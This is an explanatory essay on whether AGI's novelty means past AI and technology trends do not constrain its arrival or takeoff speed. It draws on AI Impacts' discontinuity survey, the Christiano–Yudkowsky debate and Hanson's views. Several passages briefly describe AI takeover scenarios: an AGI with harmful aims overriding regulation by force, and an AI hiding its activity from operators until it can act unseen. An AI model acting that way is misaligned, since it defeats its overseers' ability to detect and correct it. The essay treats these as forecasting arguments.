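# The argument that AGI is a different kind of thing, so past AI trends do not constrain it

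## What the argument claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. To predict when it will arrive and how fast the world will change when it does, forecasters often start from trends in existing AI, such as chess ratings, test scores and the price of computing power. They fit a line to the past figures and extend it.

Some people think this method fails for AGI. Earlier AI programs, in their view, were tools for particular jobs, such as playing chess or recognising faces, whereas AGI will be able to take on any job, including ones that nobody designed it for. A record of improving tools would then hold little information about AGI. Many who think so go on to expect that AGI will arrive, or take effect, abruptly. Their reasoning has three steps:

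1. AGI differs in kind from earlier AI.
2. Trends in earlier AI therefore do not constrain when AGI arrives or how large its effects are.
3. An abrupt jump is therefore likely.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote in 2018 that the gulf between chimpanzees and humans might lead someone to infer that intelligence is "very unlike other technologies". He preferred another explanation of the gulf. In 2021 he debated the point with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI and who argued for abrupt change.

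Reducing Suffering's *Artificial general intelligence as a continuation of existing software and societal trends* disputes that AGI differs in kind. It contrasts AGI with aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, which rest on fairly simple principles of physics and so could improve suddenly. The world economy and the abilities of computers have never improved that suddenly, and the essay explains this by saying that both are sums of many parts. If one part of an economy with 100 equal parts grows tenfold, the total rises by only 9 percent. Someone who believes AGI is distinct can answer that, because it is general, it would improve many of the 100 parts at once. The two sides then disagree about whether AI will become skilled in many fields together or field by field.

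Even if AGI differs in kind from earlier AI, a past trend stops constraining it only if the difference affects what the trend measures. An AGI that reasoned in a wholly new way would still run on chips, so the price of computing would still limit how many copies could run. Past trends in chess ratings, however, might not constrain it.

The lack of a usable trend does not imply an abrupt jump to AGI. For example, suppose a forecaster extends a trend and expects AGI in 20 years, with a bell curve centered on that date and a standard deviation of 3 years. The chance of AGI within 11 years is then about 1 in 700. If the forecaster decides that the trend has no bearing on AGI and triples the standard deviation to 9 years, that chance rises to about 16 percent, and the chance that AGI takes more than 29 years rises by the same amount.

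The argument has some force against anyone who had ruled out an early AGI, but it does not make an early AGI likely. Nor would an early AGI have to arrive abruptly, since it could come through a series of small, quick steps. The argument also leaves open how large the effects would be. The first AGI might be slow, unreliable or so expensive to run that hiring people stays cheaper for years. Anyone who expects a jump needs a positive reason for it, in the form of a mechanism that makes a sudden arrival more likely.

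### Capability and effect

A jump in AI's abilities is distinct from a jump in its effects on the world. Writers on the subject use *takeoff* to mean the transition from AI with modest effects to AI far more capable than humans. Tom Davidson's 2023 essay *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* divides this into "capabilities takeoff", how quickly AI's abilities improve around the time of AGI, and "impact takeoff", how quickly AI's effects on some part of the world grow.

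Davidson guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. Going from actually doing 20 percent to doing more than 95 percent would take about ten years, provided AI did what its makers intended, because new technologies spread slowly, workers resist replacement, and people hesitate to hand over decisions. Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* points out that AI's effects can also grow faster than its abilities. In an extreme case, regulations keep AI out of the economy almost entirely until an AGI with harmful aims overrides them by force, so the effects arrive all at once even though the abilities may have grown gradually.

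Christiano proposed defining takeoff speed by its effect on world output. In a *slow takeoff*, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. In a *fast takeoff*, the first one-year doubling, or an equally drastic change, comes without an earlier four-year doubling. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, against roughly 3 percent in recent decades, so even a slow takeoff would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier defined the terms by duration, using "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries and "fast" for those that last minutes to days, according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

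A fast takeoff does not require any AI trend to break. A comment under the essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* models total output as human output plus AI output. In a variation on that model, human output stays at 100 and AI output quadruples every year. In the year when AI output grows from 50 to 200, the total doubles from 150 to 300. Four years before that year began, AI output was about 0.2 and the total about 100.2, so the total grew by only half over those four years. That is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though AI output stayed on trend. If AI output triples every year, as in the comment, the total very nearly doubles in the four years beforehand, so the case is borderline.

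Davidson reached a similar conclusion from a more detailed model. Even if AI progress stayed continuous, Davidson estimated about a 15 percent chance that it would take less than a year to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. One reason is that AI would by then be speeding up AI research, which alone shortened the transition by a factor of about 2.5 in the model's simulations. Someone can therefore fully trust the trends and still expect drastic change.

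The question matters largely because it affects how much warning people would get. In a slow takeoff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, people will see that something enormous is under way before the situation becomes desperate, and they will have time to prepare. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, writes in its textbook that if present trends extend all the way to the most powerful systems, governments can see new capabilities coming and regulate more easily. Safety researchers would also have time to work on systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones.

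The other concern is that sudden progress could concentrate power. Gradual progress gives rivals time to copy a leader, while a company or state that reached AGI in one leap might be so far ahead that nobody could stop it. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage". Katja Grace of AI Impacts thought that a small group, or a group of AI systems, could take over the world without a step change, but that this was less likely than with one. In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace, 2018), she gave the prospect of such a takeover as the reason for collecting arguments about sudden progress.

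### Measuring a jump

To say whether jumps are rare, a researcher first needs a way to size them. AI Impacts works with *progress metrics*, quantities that show over time how good a technology is, such as a chess rating or the cost of a unit of output. A *discontinuity* is an advance that puts a progress metric far above its earlier trend, and its size is a number of years:

size = (new value − value expected from the trend) ÷ earlier yearly rate

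Suppose a metric stands at 100 and has been rising by 2 a year. A year later it reaches 130, instead of the 102 expected from the trend. The excess is 28, and dividing it by 2 a year gives a discontinuity of 14 years.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* does the calculation in a different order and gets the same result. It divides the whole advance by the earlier yearly rate, then subtracts the years that actually passed. In its example, a metric that had been rising by 2 units a year stood at 600 five years ago and is now at 800. The advance of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

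Many technologies improve by a steady percentage, and for these the researchers extend an exponential curve. If a metric has doubled every five years and then rises eightfold in a single year, it has doubled three times, which is 15 years of progress in one year, so the discontinuity is 14 years.

The size of a discontinuity depends on which stretch of the past counts as the trend. If the metric at 100 had lately been rising by 6 a year, and a researcher used that as the earlier rate, the same leap to 130 would shrink to a discontinuity of 4 years. AI Impacts leaves this choice to the researcher's judgment and reserves the label "robust" for clear departures from an established trend, since odd points are expected in sparse or noisy data. A sudden catch-up after a long stall does not count either, because the metric has only returned to its earlier trend.

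In computer chess, for example, the record on the rating list of SSDF, the Swedish Chess Computer Association, jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years of progress at previous rates. AI Impacts calls that a discontinuity, though under its methodology a discontinuity must represent at least ten years of progress to be "substantial" and at least a hundred to be "large". The number of years also doesn't measure importance, since fourteen years' worth of progress in a field that barely moves may change less than one year's worth in a fast-moving field.

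### The case for an exception

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) applies this measure to AGI in two parts. The first part uses the *base rate*, how often something happens across a class of past cases, to estimate how likely a large discontinuity would be if nobody knew anything particular about AGI. AI Impacts judged this likelihood to be quite low because jumps of more than about ten years seemed rare on metrics that people naturally care about. The second part reviews eleven arguments that AGI might be an exception.

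Several of the eleven arguments concern a jump in capability. "Hominid variation" and "Brain scaling" draw on the difference between humans and their evolutionary relatives, and "Awesome AlphaZero" draws on a game-playing program that may already have broken a trend. "One algorithm" is the idea that intelligence might be simple enough for researchers to find in one step. AI Impacts replied that discontinuities are rare even though people have invented many simple things. "Intelligence explosion" is the idea that AI will improve AI, each round faster than the last. Strictly, this is acceleration rather than a discontinuity, though it could feel like one. AI Impacts replied that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate. It added that quantitative models showing very fast growth could make the argument strong.

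Other entries concern how capabilities turn into effects, and AI Impacts often objected that the mechanisms apply to far more than AGI. "Deployment scaling" is based on the fact that one finished AGI can be copied a huge number of times. AI Impacts replied that the same is true of any software, and that a new audio player causes no upheaval because each copy replaces a slightly worse audio player. "Train vs. test" is a variant in which the hardware for vast numbers of copies will already exist if finding and training an AGI takes far more computing power than running one. AI Impacts gave much the same reply. The "Uneven skills" argument is that a machine good enough to replace a human at everything a job requires will be far better than a human at some of it. AI Impacts replied that the same should hold whenever one process replaces another, yet large discontinuities remain rare.

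The "payoff thresholds" argument is that steady progress can produce a sudden jump in usefulness, as when gradually improving boats become able to reach the next island. AI Impacts replied with a hypothetical gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres a second. Makers whose guns manage 100 metres a second would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price, and value for money would hardly jump. AI Impacts admitted that this reply is theoretical and that it did not know how well the evidence supports it. The reply is also weaker when nobody knows where the threshold is, because nobody can then budget for crossing it.

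A threshold argument must still explain why AGI would be special, and "Human-competition threshold" tries to. People do work throughout the economy, so a machine's value might jump when it goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better. AI Impacts responded that people differ widely in skill and that machines will overtake them at different times on different tasks. AI Impacts would reconsider if human ability turned out to vary very little on some dimension that matters everywhere.

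AI Impacts found the arguments "uncompelling, but not decisively so", and called the question open because many thinkers on the topic disagree. Grace also suspected that the collection was missing something, because so many people who had studied the matter expected a sudden change. The page was last changed in May 2020, so the verdict does not reflect AI progress since then.

The idea that AGI is a different kind of thing is part of the question that frames the list, which is whether AGI differs from other technologies in a way that favours a discontinuity. None of the eleven entries is called "different kind of thing", but "Starting high" comes closest to stating the idea. In that entry, AGI is the first member of an especially novel class, so it might start at a high level on a measure where there had been no earlier progress.

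## Does being the first of its kind exempt AGI from the base rate?

AI Impacts measures a jump by dividing its size by the earlier yearly rate of progress, but a new kind of thing has no earlier rate. The number of Xootr-brand scooters went from zero to one on the first day of production, which by this measure is infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts leaves such cases out of its base rate. Counting them would make jumps look common without showing how established trends behave, because every metric that starts at zero has to rise above zero at some point.

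People who expect a sudden AGI can argue that a base rate does not fully apply to it if that rate excludes metrics that start from zero. If AGI is the first of its kind, some of its metrics will also start from zero.

### Starting high

The entry "Starting high" on AI Impacts' list of arguments argues that a new kind of thing can start high on some metrics. The first roller coaster raised the number of roller coasters from zero to one, which is unimportant in itself, but it also raised "most joy caused by a roller coaster" from zero to some positive amount. Past trends don't limit how large that first amount can be. The first aeroplane did not fly far, fast or high, but it was 40 feet wide, and nobody had built up to that width from albatross-sized machines. Width matters little to society, but if an unimportant metric can start high, perhaps an important one can too.

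Besides AGI's novelty, AI Impacts gives two reasons why AGI might be especially likely to break from past trends. The first is that a mature AGI would far exceed present abilities, which suggests that even the most basic working AGI would have large effects. The second is that a poor but working AGI may be impossible. AI Impacts did not understand the basis for the second reason well enough to explain it, but offered two guesses. AGI might need so few insights that a partial version quickly becomes a complete one, or the work leading up to it might be useless until the end, as half of a word processor would be.

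Humans are some evidence against the last reason. If an ideal AGI would be much smarter than a person, then people show that a much less capable general intelligence can still work.

AI Impacts' main reply is that if AGI suddenly had a new trait strong enough to transform the economy, older and broader metrics, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would jump too. Those metrics have past trends, so the base rate applies to them. On this view, the known examples of high starts are trivial because people have usually been pursuing important things by other means already.

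This reply shows that newness alone does not exempt AGI's effects from the base rate, since they would fall on things people already care about and often measure. It does not show that AGI will start low. It also assumes that the broad metric responds quickly and that somebody tracks it. Suppose a company trains a system that can do most office work, and other firms take ten years to adopt it. Profits would climb over a decade even though the ability arrived at once, so an analyst looking for a jump in profits would find none. Some of the quantities that worry people most, such as how easily a small group could seize power, have no data series to check. AI Impacts acknowledged that it might not have looked properly at how unusual new technologies affect very broad metrics.

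AI Impacts would take "Starting high" more seriously if someone found a technology that started high on an interesting metric without affecting any broader one. Historical evidence that valuable technologies tend to start high would also strengthen the case, and so would new arguments that AGI in particular will.

Some historical evidence points the other way. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Rick Korzekwa (2022) wrote that the first version of a major technology almost always has little practical value. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not make enough penicillin to save the first patient, and the first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication. Improvement then tended to be fast. The highest intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years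 between 1800 and 1945, but about every six months for more than 15 years after the laser. These are impressions from case studies, and Korzekwa gave roughly even odds that at least one of the essay's four patterns is mostly wrong.

The clearest exception Korzekwa knew of is the first nuclear weapon, which worked as a weapon straight away. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* attributed this to physics, since even the crude bomb dropped on Hiroshima was far more powerful than any conventional one. Korzekwa answered that the laser's physical advantage over other lights was at least as great, yet the first laser was not very useful. Korzekwa thought the difference was the cost of each attempt. Lasers were cheap to build and improve, whereas the Hiroshima bomb used about a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, so its designers needed the first one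 to work well. By that reasoning, AGI is more likely to be highly capable from the start if developers cannot afford to build and test weaker versions first.

### The historical survey

The base rate comes mainly from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey the group kept extending until April 2020. The researchers gathered around ninety suggestions of possible jumps from Facebook, Quora, acquaintances, a public bounty and image searches for graphs showing abrupt changes. They then looked for metrics with usable data.

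They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 jumps of more than ten years. One event often moved several related trends, so those 88 jumps came from 63 events. Ten events caused a jump that was both large (at least a hundred years' worth) and robust (a clear break from an established trend):

| Event | Metric | Size in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
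| Steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing (military payload) | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
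| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing (military payload) | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Several of these had little practical effect at the time. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after a few weeks. The size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump also depends on how the trend is drawn. The size of British warships, which stood in for ships in general, had been growing faster than exponentially, and on a curve that allows for this the jump shrinks from about 400 years to 11 or 13.

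Still, the cable and the transatlantic flight weaken the claim that new kinds of things never start high on metrics people care about. Ships had long held the records for carrying people and messages across the ocean, and both records jumped when the plane and the cable broke them. The jumps fit the other half of AI Impacts' reply, though, because they appeared in metrics that already had a history.

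The published counts are not all consistent. Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the number of trends as 37 at the start and 38 at the end. The second figure fits the percentages, since Grace reports that 20 trends, or 53 percent, had a jump of some kind, and 20 out of 37 would be 54 percent. AI Impacts' 2018 page on AGI mentions only "around five" verified jumps. That count dates from an early stage of the work and covers jumps of more than ten years, so it is comparable to the 63 such jumps in the later survey, 15 of them robust, rather than to the ten in the table. AI Impacts last updated the 2018 page a month after the survey, but left the old count and the phrase "extremely low base rate" in place. Grace concluded from the survey that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

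The survey doesn't reliably measure how often large jumps occur. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had a large, robust jump at some point, but AI Impacts had picked trends that seemed likely to contain one. Four of the ten events come from three closely related metrics for crossing the Atlantic. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends, although it may have missed jumps in trends it followed for only part of their history.

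The fact that a trend jumped once in several centuries is also weak evidence about whether a jump will coincide with one particular milestone. The share of total progress that came in large robust jumps is a better guide, and it averaged about 14 percent across the trends. That figure is probably too high for technology in general, because of how the researchers chose the trends. But in a field that moves as fast as AI, a jump worth five years of progress would be a shock, and the survey would not count it.

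Fifteen of the survey's 38 trends sharply changed their rate of progress at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace described this link as a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a forecaster extending a trend after a jump should expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old rate.

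### Jumps in performance and jumps in value

The survey also bears on the "Payoff thresholds" argument. If AI Impacts is right that the cost of crossing a threshold offsets most of the gain, as in its example of faster guns, history should contain more jumps in technical features than in value.

The data somewhat support this. Sixteen of the trends concerned features of products, such as the size of ships, and these averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the past trend in energy per weight, but not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same blast. However, the evidence on value itself is thin, because only three trends measured net value, counting costs as well as performance. None of them jumped, but Grace noted that they were especially hard to measure, so the researchers could easily have missed a jump.

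Cost per blast may also be the wrong measure of what nuclear weapons changed. The reader who disagreed with Korzekwa argued that the bomb reshaped world politics because physics allows so much energy in so little mass, and that a line through the history of explosives would never have revealed this. Measurements of the atomic masses of uranium and its fission products would have revealed it. The same reader concluded that we can learn nothing from history about something as unprecedented as AGI, and that anyone free to choose the metric and period can make any advance look smooth. The warning about choosing metrics and periods is fair, but AI Impacts found ten clear breaks after looking at particular metrics, so its method does not make everything look smooth. A physicist who knew the atomic masses had a specific reason to expect a jump, and the claim that AGI is unprecedented does not supply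 a reason of that kind.

In two of the ten cases, someone could have anticipated the jump from trends in the new technology, though not from the older record. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liners averaged in 1909. If it had had the range to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Aeroplanes then got faster for 16 years before they could fly far enough to count toward the transatlantic record. When they could, they crossed at about four times the speed of the best liner. The other case is long-range missiles. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross an ocean, so the first one to do so was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace thought that someone watching the speed of rockets could have predicted this.

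### Hanson on lumpiness

The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar base rate from other evidence. He uses *lumpiness* to mean how much progress comes in a few large steps instead of many small ones. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018), he pointed out that if each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year, the spread from obscure papers to famous ones looks nearly the same in most fields. If AI research were unusually lumpy, a few AI papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations. Hanson expected that they did not, but he left the test for others to run. He also noted that the test might miss a gigantic advance, because citations might reflect only a paper's rank within its field.

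Hanson developed the case in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019. Studies find that most innovation consists of many small improvements, and big ideas usually need a lot of small ones before they work. The best locomotives since about 1800 improved unevenly, but the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. AI had gone through booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, and each time people pointed to demonstrations of things machines had never done before. Hanson granted that AlphaGo, a program that mastered the board game Go, was a jump, but thought it no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

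Eliezer Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human knowledge of the game and played better than its predecessor, AlphaGo. Robin Hanson replied that one large earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, though two big "lumps" (unusually large advances) in a row would be stronger evidence. He accepted that nuclear weapons and the origin of humans were big lumps.

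The chance that AGI arrives surprisingly early depends on how lumpy progress is, meaning how much of it comes from a few big discoveries rather than many small ones. Suppose AGI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, the chance is about half a percent every year, including next year. If it depends on 100 discoveries that must come one after another, each equally unpredictable, the standard deviation of the total is only about 20 years, and AGI next year is practically impossible. These results depend heavily on the assumed average. Hanson thought in 2019 that AGI was at least a century away, perhaps several.

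That estimate also relied on past rates. In 2012 Hanson had asked how far AI researchers thought their own subfields had come toward human-level performance, and extended the same pace. If a researcher had seen a tenth of the distance covered in 20 years, the remainder would take another 180. Katja Grace discussed a later survey that asked a similar question in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*. She said many respondents reported that progress had sped up, and the extrapolation was reasonably close to the estimate researchers gave when asked directly, which was about 45 years. Among those who had been in the field for a long time, it was still hundreds of years. A method whose results vary this much with recent experience is a weak basis for a date. Hanson's view of lumpiness could still be right, since many small steps can follow one another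 quickly.

In *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson (2023) still called three things "quite rare": very lumpy advances, technologies that broadly improve abilities, and powerful technologies that a single project keeps secret for a long time. A reader objected that the first two probably go together, because an AI that could improve itself would make fast progress.

Grace conceded part of that point in the 2021 interview. She said a strong intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI ever faster, would be strange enough that she would not dismiss it just because other technologies rarely jump, but she still wanted a further argument for expecting one. She also argued that for an explosion to go from nothing to very fast, AI's usefulness for AI research would first have to go from "meh to suddenly quite good", which would itself be a jump of the kind the survey counts. If AI instead becomes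 useful to researchers gradually, the explosion would also build gradually, and people would have some warning.

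## Humans, chimpanzees and the missing precursors

The human and chimpanzee lineages split several million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. The two species still have similar genes and bodies, and a human brain is only three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's. Yet only humans build cities and nuclear power plants. Some people conclude that a small change in design can take a creature from having almost no general intelligence to having it in full, and that AI might make the same leap. This is the main positive reason for thinking that AGI will differ in kind from earlier AI, and Yudkowsky relies on it heavily.

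An Astral Codex Ten essay converted the leap from chimpanzee-like ancestors to modern humans into AI's timescale. If animal evolution began 500 million years ago, the seven million years of that leap are about 1.4 percent of the total. The same share of AI's history, counted from the mid-1950s, is about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably could not double the world economy, so going from there to human level in a year would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. The comparison is forced, as the essay notes, because nothing ties the two speeds together. The leap also had intermediate stages, such as *Homo erectus*, which probably had language but no mathematics and spread across most of the Old World.

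Equal increases in brain size have not brought equal gains. According to the same essay, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the later increase led to spaceships. Developers might likewise enlarge AI systems many times with modest results before one enlargement brings a far larger gain. AI Impacts answered a related argument by pointing out that if extra hardware brings outsized gains, developers will already be using a lot of it by the time they approach AGI.

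### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, explained the gap between humans and chimpanzees without treating intelligence as special. A chimpanzee's survival depends little on making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at these things could go unused for a very long time. Natural selection also cannot look ahead, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even when their group gains a lot. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they have a strong reason to look early for any simple change that would make an AI far more useful.

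Astral Codex Ten compared evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. On the day it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions. Few real companies would go years without a sales department by mistake.

Grace told Filan something similar, using an invented game called "shmess" that is much like chess. If programmers worked on chess for decades and then someone wrote the first shmess program, performance at shmess would jump from nothing to a very high standard. Most of the skill would have come from the work on chess. If they had worked only on shmess from the start, it would have taken about as long as chess did. Human intelligence may have arisen in the same way, when mental abilities that had improved gradually for an ape's life turned out to be useful for something else. The analogy also implies that AI could still jump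 on tasks that nobody has yet tried to make it do.

Christiano added that the prior probability of his story limits how far the comparison should change anyone's view of intelligence. The numbers in the following example are only an illustration. Suppose someone is initially 10 percent sure that intelligence is special, meaning that it tends to come all at once. Suppose also that if intelligence is an ordinary technology, Christiano's story has a 50 percent chance of being true, and that the story would fully explain the gap. An ordinary kind of intelligence would then produce such a gap at least half the time. A special kind could at most produce it every time. The gap can therefore do no more than double the odds that intelligence is special:

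odds before: 1 to 9 (10 percent)
odds after: at most 2 to 9 (about 18 percent)

If the story had only a 10 percent chance of being true without the evidence of the gap, the gap could multiply its odds by as much as ten, raising the probability to about 53 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on how believable the story would be to someone who had never heard of the gap. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the written record of their debate, Yudkowsky answered that theories that explain away the few awkward facts available often do not deserve a high prior.

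Yudkowsky's main answer was that the gap between humans and chimpanzees shows that a fairly small design change can open up many fields at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. Building a nuclear power plant takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and no human ancestor needed any of them to survive. Yet brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people were good enough for all three. Evolution adds only a few genes at a time, so the change from a chimpanzee-like design must have been fairly small. Yudkowsky granted that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim at generality. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, already covered many subjects in a shallow way. But researchers might still find a deeper kind of generality before shallow systems had transformed the economy.

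Christiano can accept that such changes exist, because his own account depends on simple changes that evolution had left unused. The disagreement is about whether AI developers would also leave one unused for so long that finding it causes a jump.

### Culture and language

Humans may owe their success less to individual brainpower than to learning from one another. Chimpanzees come fairly close to young children in working memory and in understanding physical objects, but are much worse at learning by imitation. Tennie and Over (2012) defended this explanation in *Cultural intelligence is key to explaining human tool use* and argued that a few key traits are enough to account for modern human tool use.

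Other researchers doubt the cultural hypothesis. Holekamp and Miikkulainen found it of limited use because general intelligence occurs in many animals, and a good explanation should cover all of them. *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?* (2017) points to a paradox: an animal that can copy others has less need to work things out for itself.

If culture explains the gap, the consequences for AI are mixed. Grace thought that an AI with good communication skills would join humanity's shared pool of knowledge. It might add to the pool faster than people do, but communication alone would not put it ahead of all humanity. Language models also start with a huge written record to learn from, whereas early humans had to build up their culture over tens of thousands of years. But a model might be unable to use most of that record until it passes some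 threshold, and then improve quickly.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, examined this possibility in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Ngo gave rough odds on the main reason why other animals lack advanced culture:

- 45 percent that evolution did not directly select for cultural skills in them, which fits Christiano's story best;
- 40 percent that such skills are not very useful without human-level mental and social abilities;
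- 15 percent that the skills are too complex for animals without those abilities to acquire.

The last two would both support rapid gains in AI, because a system that had slowly acquired the necessary abilities could then gain a lot from culture, or pick up cultural skills quickly. Culture's value can rise steeply as copying improves. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, the skill passes through nine learners on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95 percent it passes through 19, so a small gain in accuracy roughly doubles how long the skill lasts.

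Ngo also doubted that developers would do much better than evolution at spotting simple improvements. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them. Modern developers leave most of the detailed design to a training process they do not understand well, so they could easily miss something important. They may also be unable to specify the abilities they want, and instead train on whatever is easy to measure. An insight that arrives late could also have a larger effect if far more computing power is available by then.

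Ngo gave a 50 percent chance that there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, but only a 30 percent chance that humans will continually pursue all simple but powerful changes to AI. On Christiano's view, progress could still be gradual if developers missed many of these changes, as long as none of the missed ones was enormous. Ngo also noted that gradual progress in usefulness is more likely for AI because people can fill in for abilities it lacks, whereas a wild animal has to manage everything itself. Overall, Ngo moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff.

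A reader commenting on Ngo's essay *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* thought that simple changes to chimpanzees must exist, since otherwise humans could hardly have evolved. The reader found it odd to expect more jumps when developers are worse at their work. Ngo replied that Christiano's own argument has this form, because Christiano attributes the jump in human evolution to evolution's shortcomings.

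### One missing insight

The chimpanzee comparison supports the "One algorithm" argument on AI Impacts' list, that a single insight might be enough for AGI. Christiano calls such an insight "secret sauce". AI Impacts' reasons for believing in one include that evolution found human intelligence fairly quickly, and that the mental moves needed for Go might be most of what many other intellectual tasks require. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, might already be the algorithm. In that case the insight is no longer missing and the remaining work is mostly adding hardware, which would traditionally suggest gradual progress.

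Christiano thought that single decisive insights were uncommon in the history of technology and that past AI applications had depended relatively little on them. When he asked for good examples, Yudkowsky offered fission weapons, AlphaGo, the Wright brothers' work on stability, and the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models. He also named AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, though he said it combined many ideas with precedents scattered around the field. AlphaFold 2 is therefore better evidence for one team getting far ahead than for one missing insight. Christiano said that transformers had helped significantly but were not a huge jump compared with making models larger.

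Christiano also expected that if general learning ability is very valuable, designers will give up speed or low cost to get it early, so the first AIs to have it would be weak. Yudkowsky called this "very plausibly true" but denied that it determined what would happen next. He argued that once the result excited people, developers might give the system 100 times more computing power, and that it might not take years to become dangerous.

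They returned to the subject in Christiano, Ngo, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2021), *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*. Christiano said small ideas rarely have big effects without a lot of further work, especially in fields that many people have already searched. Yudkowsky agreed that progress often takes a lot of work, but said this might mean the work of 20 or 200 people rather than a whole industry.

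A commenter on that conversation suspected that Yudkowsky sees general intelligence as qualitatively different from what neural networks do, much as nuclear energy required new physics, but was not convinced by that view. The chimpanzee comparison is evidence that a very general design exists, but it does not show that neural networks lack one or cannot acquire it gradually.

### Would a slightly worse AGI matter?

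Christiano's case for slow takeoff relies on *precursors*, earlier and somewhat worse versions of a technology. He argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly less capable one that would bring almost as much economic growth and military power. AGI would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed.

Yudkowsky accepted that precursors of some sort will exist, just as a nuclear pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction existed an hour before the first one that could. But he did not think it followed that a precursor must have nearly the same effects as the thing it precedes, and he gave three reasons.

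Having most of the insights needed for AGI does not necessarily give an AI most of the ability. An AI with 19 of the 20 insights it needs might perform far less than 95 percent as well as one with all 20. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their 1903 Flyer were not just slightly slower aeroplanes. AlphaGo broke the trend in Go, though in Yudkowsky's view it added little to existing AI techniques.

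Christiano replied that earlier systems will be able to do practically the same things, and that his argument does not depend on how many insights they contain. If one AI could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, he argued, another would have been able to do it in a month, years earlier, and that earlier AI would take off first. He thought AlphaGo's jump amounted to only a few years of progress, and that it happened because a large laboratory had entered a field where individual programmers had held the records. He guessed that progress in Go would look smooth after adjusting for the increase in spending, though he admitted that he did not know the history in detail. In his view, a small team could not leap ahead in the same way once the industry had invested trillions of dollars.

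Yudkowsky answered that large fields contain areas where hardly anyone is investing. The Wright brothers spent very little compared with everyone who was working on ways to travel, and companies were spending billions on software when a small team built AlphaGo. Whether a field counts as crowded depends on how broadly it is defined. Christiano's argument is stronger if AGI comes from methods that already attract heavy investment than if it comes from an unusual prototype that few people are funding.

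Yudkowsky's next reason is that the world has thresholds, so a precursor could be nearly as capable as its successor and have almost none of its effect. An AI that could hide 95 percent of its activity would wait, because its operators might catch it, while one that could hide everything would act. Regulation also creates thresholds, since an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval takes far longer.

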